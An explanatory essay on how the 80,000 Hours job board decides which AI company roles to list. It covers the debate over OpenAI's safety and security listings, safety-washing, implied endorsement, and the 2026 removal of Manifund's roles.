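In July 2025, Barnes described three limits in comments on the EA Forum. The board doesn't list capabilities roles at frontier AI companies, meaning jobs that mainly involve making AI models more powerful. It doesn't list roles the team thinks are net harmful in the hope that a board user will do less harm than someone else would, which Barnes called "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It also doesn't list jobs that do good only if the person does them badly, such as a job someone takes on a capabilities team to slow it down.

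He said the board might make an exception for a role in which the average person taking it would make the world worse but a board user would make it better, because users typically know more about EA. He couldn't immediately think of an example.

The difference between the second limit and the exception is easier to see with invented numbers, where a minus sign means harm:

| Role | Effect of average entrant | Effect of board user | Could the board list it? |
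|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −4 | No |
| B | −2 | +1 | Possibly |

Replacing the average entrant with a board user improves the outcome by 6 in role A and by 3 in role B. The team still won't list role A, because the user would do harm in it. This is a sensible rule for a public board, since nobody can reliably estimate what an unknown rival candidate would have done. The exception is riskier, because the team can't check how well informed an applicant is.

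### How the rule for AI companies tightened

Much of the public argument about AI companies followed Raemon's (2024) forum post, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, which called for the board to drop the company altogether. By then 80,000 Hours was already much stricter than it had been a year earlier.

In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, who works in AI safety, emailed 80,000 Hours staff to object to several listings, including IT support and software engineering jobs at OpenAI, and product manager and "Prompt Engineer and Librarian" jobs at Anthropic. He argued that both companies were racing to build more powerful models and that the board didn't warn applicants about this. 80,000 Hours kept the other roles but removed the software job because it now looked more focused on capabilities than the advert the team had originally received.

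Ellen published his complaint in February 2024. Benjamin Hilton, then at 80,000 Hours, replied that for some readers a job at an AI lab could be the best career step "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. In 2023 he had also recommended the labs as places to build career capital, because people can learn a lot from high-performing teams and gain a respected credential and useful connections.

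Barnes agreed with Hilton but removed the prompt engineer role, which the team had concluded was below the bar. In 2023, the team had added links to its article on working at AI labs to the companies' descriptions. Barnes explained that applicants had seen no warning because the team had accidentally deleted these links a few weeks before Ellen's post. The team then restored them.

The team removed a role after each complaint, so outside criticism worked. Less reassuringly, the prompt engineer job was still on the board nine months after Ellen first flagged it.

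The larger change came in mid-2024, after safety staff left OpenAI and the press reported on its treatment of departing employees. Replying to Raemon, Barnes said the board used to list OpenAI roles that were "more tangentially safety-related" but now listed only roles in information security and direct safety work. Ellen objected that this description left out the plainly non-safety roles Hilton had defended, and counted 33 Anthropic jobs still on the board.

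| Date | Companies | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Leading AI labs | Some non-safety roles qualify |
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI | Only information security and direct safety work |
| July 2025 | All frontier AI companies | No capabilities roles |

The 2025 rule covers more companies, but on its own it excludes fewer kinds of job than the 2024 limit on OpenAI. The 2024 limit would exclude IT support and lobbying jobs, for example, but a ban on capabilities roles wouldn't, because people in those jobs don't build models.

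### The case for dropping OpenAI

Raemon argued that OpenAI no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt. It had promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, but had provided far less and then disbanded the team. It had also made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Helen Toner, a former board member, had said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, misled the board. Several former employees had said that the company's safety culture wasn't on track to handle much more powerful AI.

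Raemon accepted that some people might still do good at the company, but they would need a clear plan, confidence in their own judgement and the skill to work with leaders they couldn't fully trust. Raemon thought a public job board was a poor way to find such people. To regain its standing, the company would have to make sacrifices that it couldn't easily fake, and a new safety team would not be enough.

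Barnes agreed with much of this and said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise work on existential risk. He defended listing the security roles, arguing that even a reckless company doesn't want competitors to get its models, and that the world is safer if the models don't leak. This is a good argument because it doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. Raemon still weakly disagreed, preferring to put pressure on the company, but chose not to argue further.

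The safety roles are harder to defend. Barnes thought talented people could do very important work in them, even if the roles had little political power and lower priority than capabilities work. That may be true, but only if the jobs are real safety jobs.

### Testing a team instead of a job title

Raemon asked how Barnes would recognise safety-washing, or presenting work as AI safety when it does little to reduce risk. Raemon's example was an OpenAI advert for an alignment researcher. The duties included writing machine learning code, running experiments and building interfaces for collecting human data. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that this was really a capabilities role with some token alignment language.

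Barnes replied that the board already left out some OpenAI roles because the team wasn't confident that they focused on safety. He had increasingly been judging roles by the team they belonged to:

| OpenAI team | Stated work | Barnes's view in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | Making AI follow human intent even when people can no longer supervise it directly | Excited for people to join, unless the published research doesn't match |
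| Preparedness | Tracking and preparing for catastrophic risks from frontier models | Good for people to work on |
| Safety Systems | Includes finding new kinds of failure and sharing lessons with the industry | Depends on the role; the board may need to be more selective |

He said it would count against listing a team's roles if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal changed to be less about safety. His updates of 5 July and 8 August 2024 covered changes to the notice on OpenAI's listings but no decision about any of the three teams.

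The test is better than reading job titles because outsiders can examine published research. But a team could pass both parts while its employer denied it the computing power it needed, as Raemon said had happened to the superalignment team. A year is also a long time for someone who joins in the second month.

Barnes said the crux was that he didn't expect the team descriptions to be "straightforward lies". Raemon thought this was the wrong standard, because a company can also describe its work ambiguously, deceive itself about how useful the work is, or sincerely pursue a bad plan. Work on current models might teach researchers how to control much more powerful ones, or the researchers might only believe that it does. In either case the team would publish papers and have a safety goal, so Barnes's two signs wouldn't distinguish between them.

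Raemon also asked how likely a role would have to be a sham before Barnes stopped listing it. Barnes didn't feel confident giving a probability. The answer depends on how much harm a sham role does. Suppose a genuine alignment role does 10 units of good and a disguised capabilities role does 4 units of harm. Listing the job then has positive expected value if the chance of a sham is below about 71%, so it would be worth listing at Raemon's 60%. If the disguised role does 15 units of harm, the limit falls to 40%, and the job would not be worth listing. So two people who agree about how honest OpenAI's adverts are could still disagree about whether to list the jobs.

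### Whether a listing endorses the employer

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the EA movement, doubted that readers would separate a role from its employer. In the discussion of Raemon's post, he pointed out that 80,000 Hours is known for helping people have a positive impact and seems to endorse many of the organisations on its board. He suggested two sections, one for roles at organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind and another, preferably under a different brand, for any role that might do a lot of good. He said he would reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users took listings as endorsements of the organisations.

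Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wanted 80,000 Hours to recommend the best jobs it knew of and be blunt about the employers. He compared it to a rating agency, which fails at its main task if it can't give bad ratings. In his draft notice, he likened taking a job at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in order to reduce the harm it causes, and advised against all OpenAI roles outside safety and computer security.

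Cotton-Barratt thought such bluntness could escalate conflict and expose applicants to a hostile employer. But he largely accepted the comparison with a rating agency, and his own draft kept the tobacco analogy. Habryka liked the idea of separate sections. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how harmful OpenAI was, which changing the job board's layout couldn't resolve.

Barnes acknowledged that implied endorsement could be a problem and changed the notice on OpenAI's listings twice that summer:

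| Version in 2024 | Main wording |
|---|---|
| Early July | A "leading" company; "considerations" about working there; a mention of news stories about its safety work |
| 5 July | Still "leading"; recommends specific positions, and not necessarily others |
| 8 August | A "frontier" company; "posts" specific opportunities; "concerns about doing harm"; concerns about HR practices |

The August version used some of Raemon's proposed wording, such as replacing "leading", which sounded like praise, with "frontier". It left out a proposed sentence telling applicants to judge for themselves whether a role was net positive. 80,000 Hours also added the new phrase about doing harm to the Anthropic and Google DeepMind notices.

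Raemon called the August text an improvement. Neel Nanda, another commenter, also welcomed it but thought it linked to the wrong article about HR practices. The linked article was about restrictions on talking to regulators, and he would rather warn a friend about OpenAI's threat to take back equity that employees had already earned.

The changes made the notice more accurate, but it could only help people who saw it. In late July one commenter looked for it and couldn't find it. Most voters in the 2022 poll about career-capital roles had missed the board's explanation, which is another reason to doubt that a notice would reach many users. Cotton-Barratt's two sections would have been harder to overlook.

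### Who needs to see the advert

A commenter called Elizabeth questioned the value of the listing even if the job was good. OpenAI was already the best-known AI company, so she thought anyone who learned of its safety jobs only from the board was unlikely to contribute much to safety. The listing might instead persuade someone undecided, because 80,000 Hours' reputation would improve the company's. She made an exception for security specialists, who might not think of applying to OpenAI.

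Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, defended a broad standard under which the board would list any job that could, on some plausible set of values and beliefs, be among the most impactful for the right person. But he wasn't convinced that the OpenAI safety listings would change anyone's plans for the better, and he didn't object to dropping them. If many users turned out to be newcomers who ignored disclaimers, he would want the board to show roles that needed careful thought only to users who asked to see them.

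Elizabeth's argument is persuasive when applied to people who already follow AI safety closely, but weaker for everyone else, because a person can know OpenAI well without knowing that a particular team is hiring this month. Still, the more a listing works by persuading people who already know about the job, the more its value depends on the board being right about OpenAI.

Elizabeth also thought a job board shouldn't list a company that had held employees' earned pay hostage. Kaufman agreed that the behaviour was terrible but opposed a fixed rule, because a badly paid government job can still be worth taking. Elizabeth replied that low pay is visible from the start, whereas OpenAI had misled people about the terms. A broken promise can also reduce a role's impact. Another commenter, Rebecca, pointed out that researchers who don't get the resources they need may struggle even to build career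 capital.

### The objections of 2025

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, had supported Raemon's proposal and wanted the EA movement to stigmatise work on more powerful AI. In July 2025 he complained that the board still listed dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including some in capabilities and lobbying. Barnes asked which of them he considered capabilities roles and described the board's policy against listing such roles.

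Miller then raised the more basic objection that he saw no serious reason to think anyone could reliably control AI far more capable than people. If no one can, he argued, all safety research at companies trying to build such AI is safety-washing, because it creates false confidence and encourages the companies to continue. Another commenter, JackM, replied that there were real proposals for controlling it, such as using advanced AI to help oversee still more advanced systems, and that he wanted people who worried about the risks to hold these jobs.

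Barnes's limits don't resolve Miller's objection, because they assume that safety work at these companies can succeed. If Miller is right, an alignment job there is harmful even if its advert is honest. But doubt about whether control is possible isn't enough to support his conclusion. If there is a reasonable chance that it is possible, and the companies will continue anyway, having nobody inside working on it could be much worse than having someone there. His argument also gives little reason to rule out security jobs that keep dangerous models from spreading.

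Jason, another forum user, worried more narrowly that readers would assume the work was worth doing well, because the board's tagline calls its jobs "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. If the real reason for listing a job was to keep a worse person out of it, he thought 80,000 Hours would have to say so very clearly. He compared listing a job for that reason to advertising prison guard jobs as a way to advance social justice while believing that prison work is deplorable. In reply, Barnes ruled out such listings, which largely meets the objection.

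### The removal of Manifund's roles

Later in 2026, Barnes mentioned in a forum comment that he had taken down the opportunities at Manifund, a charity that funds AI safety and other EA projects, "on reading the news". He hadn't announced the removal. He didn't name the news, but it was probably the 11 September announcement, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026). Ellison had worked there since July under the pseudonym "Carol". She had run Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and had served a prison sentence.

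Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, wrote that he believed in redemption and wanted to give Caroline Ellison a chance to contribute. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reported that the hire caused a public stir. Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that neither Ellison nor Manifund had earned the trust the decision required. Chen replied that the Centre's actions were reasonable and apologised for making its work harder.

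The removal fits awkwardly with the rule that 80,000 Hours endorses roles, not organisations. Barnes had lost confidence in OpenAI too, but he kept its security and safety roles after considering what each team did. He removed all of Manifund's roles, and said this was because he opposed future collaboration with the organisation.

Size may justify some of the difference, though Barnes didn't make this argument. Austin Chen estimated that Manifund had the equivalent of two full-time staff, so a new colleague could hardly work apart from the people who made the decision. A small funder also depends on other organisations' willingness to work with it, and a role there does less good if they refuse. By contrast, a security engineer at OpenAI can protect its models whatever outsiders think of its leaders.

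He thought most EA organisations had reached the same decision about Manifund without announcing it. Habryka sees 80,000 Hours as a rating agency, and on that view the silence is a failing, because a bad rating is of little use to applicants who never hear about it.
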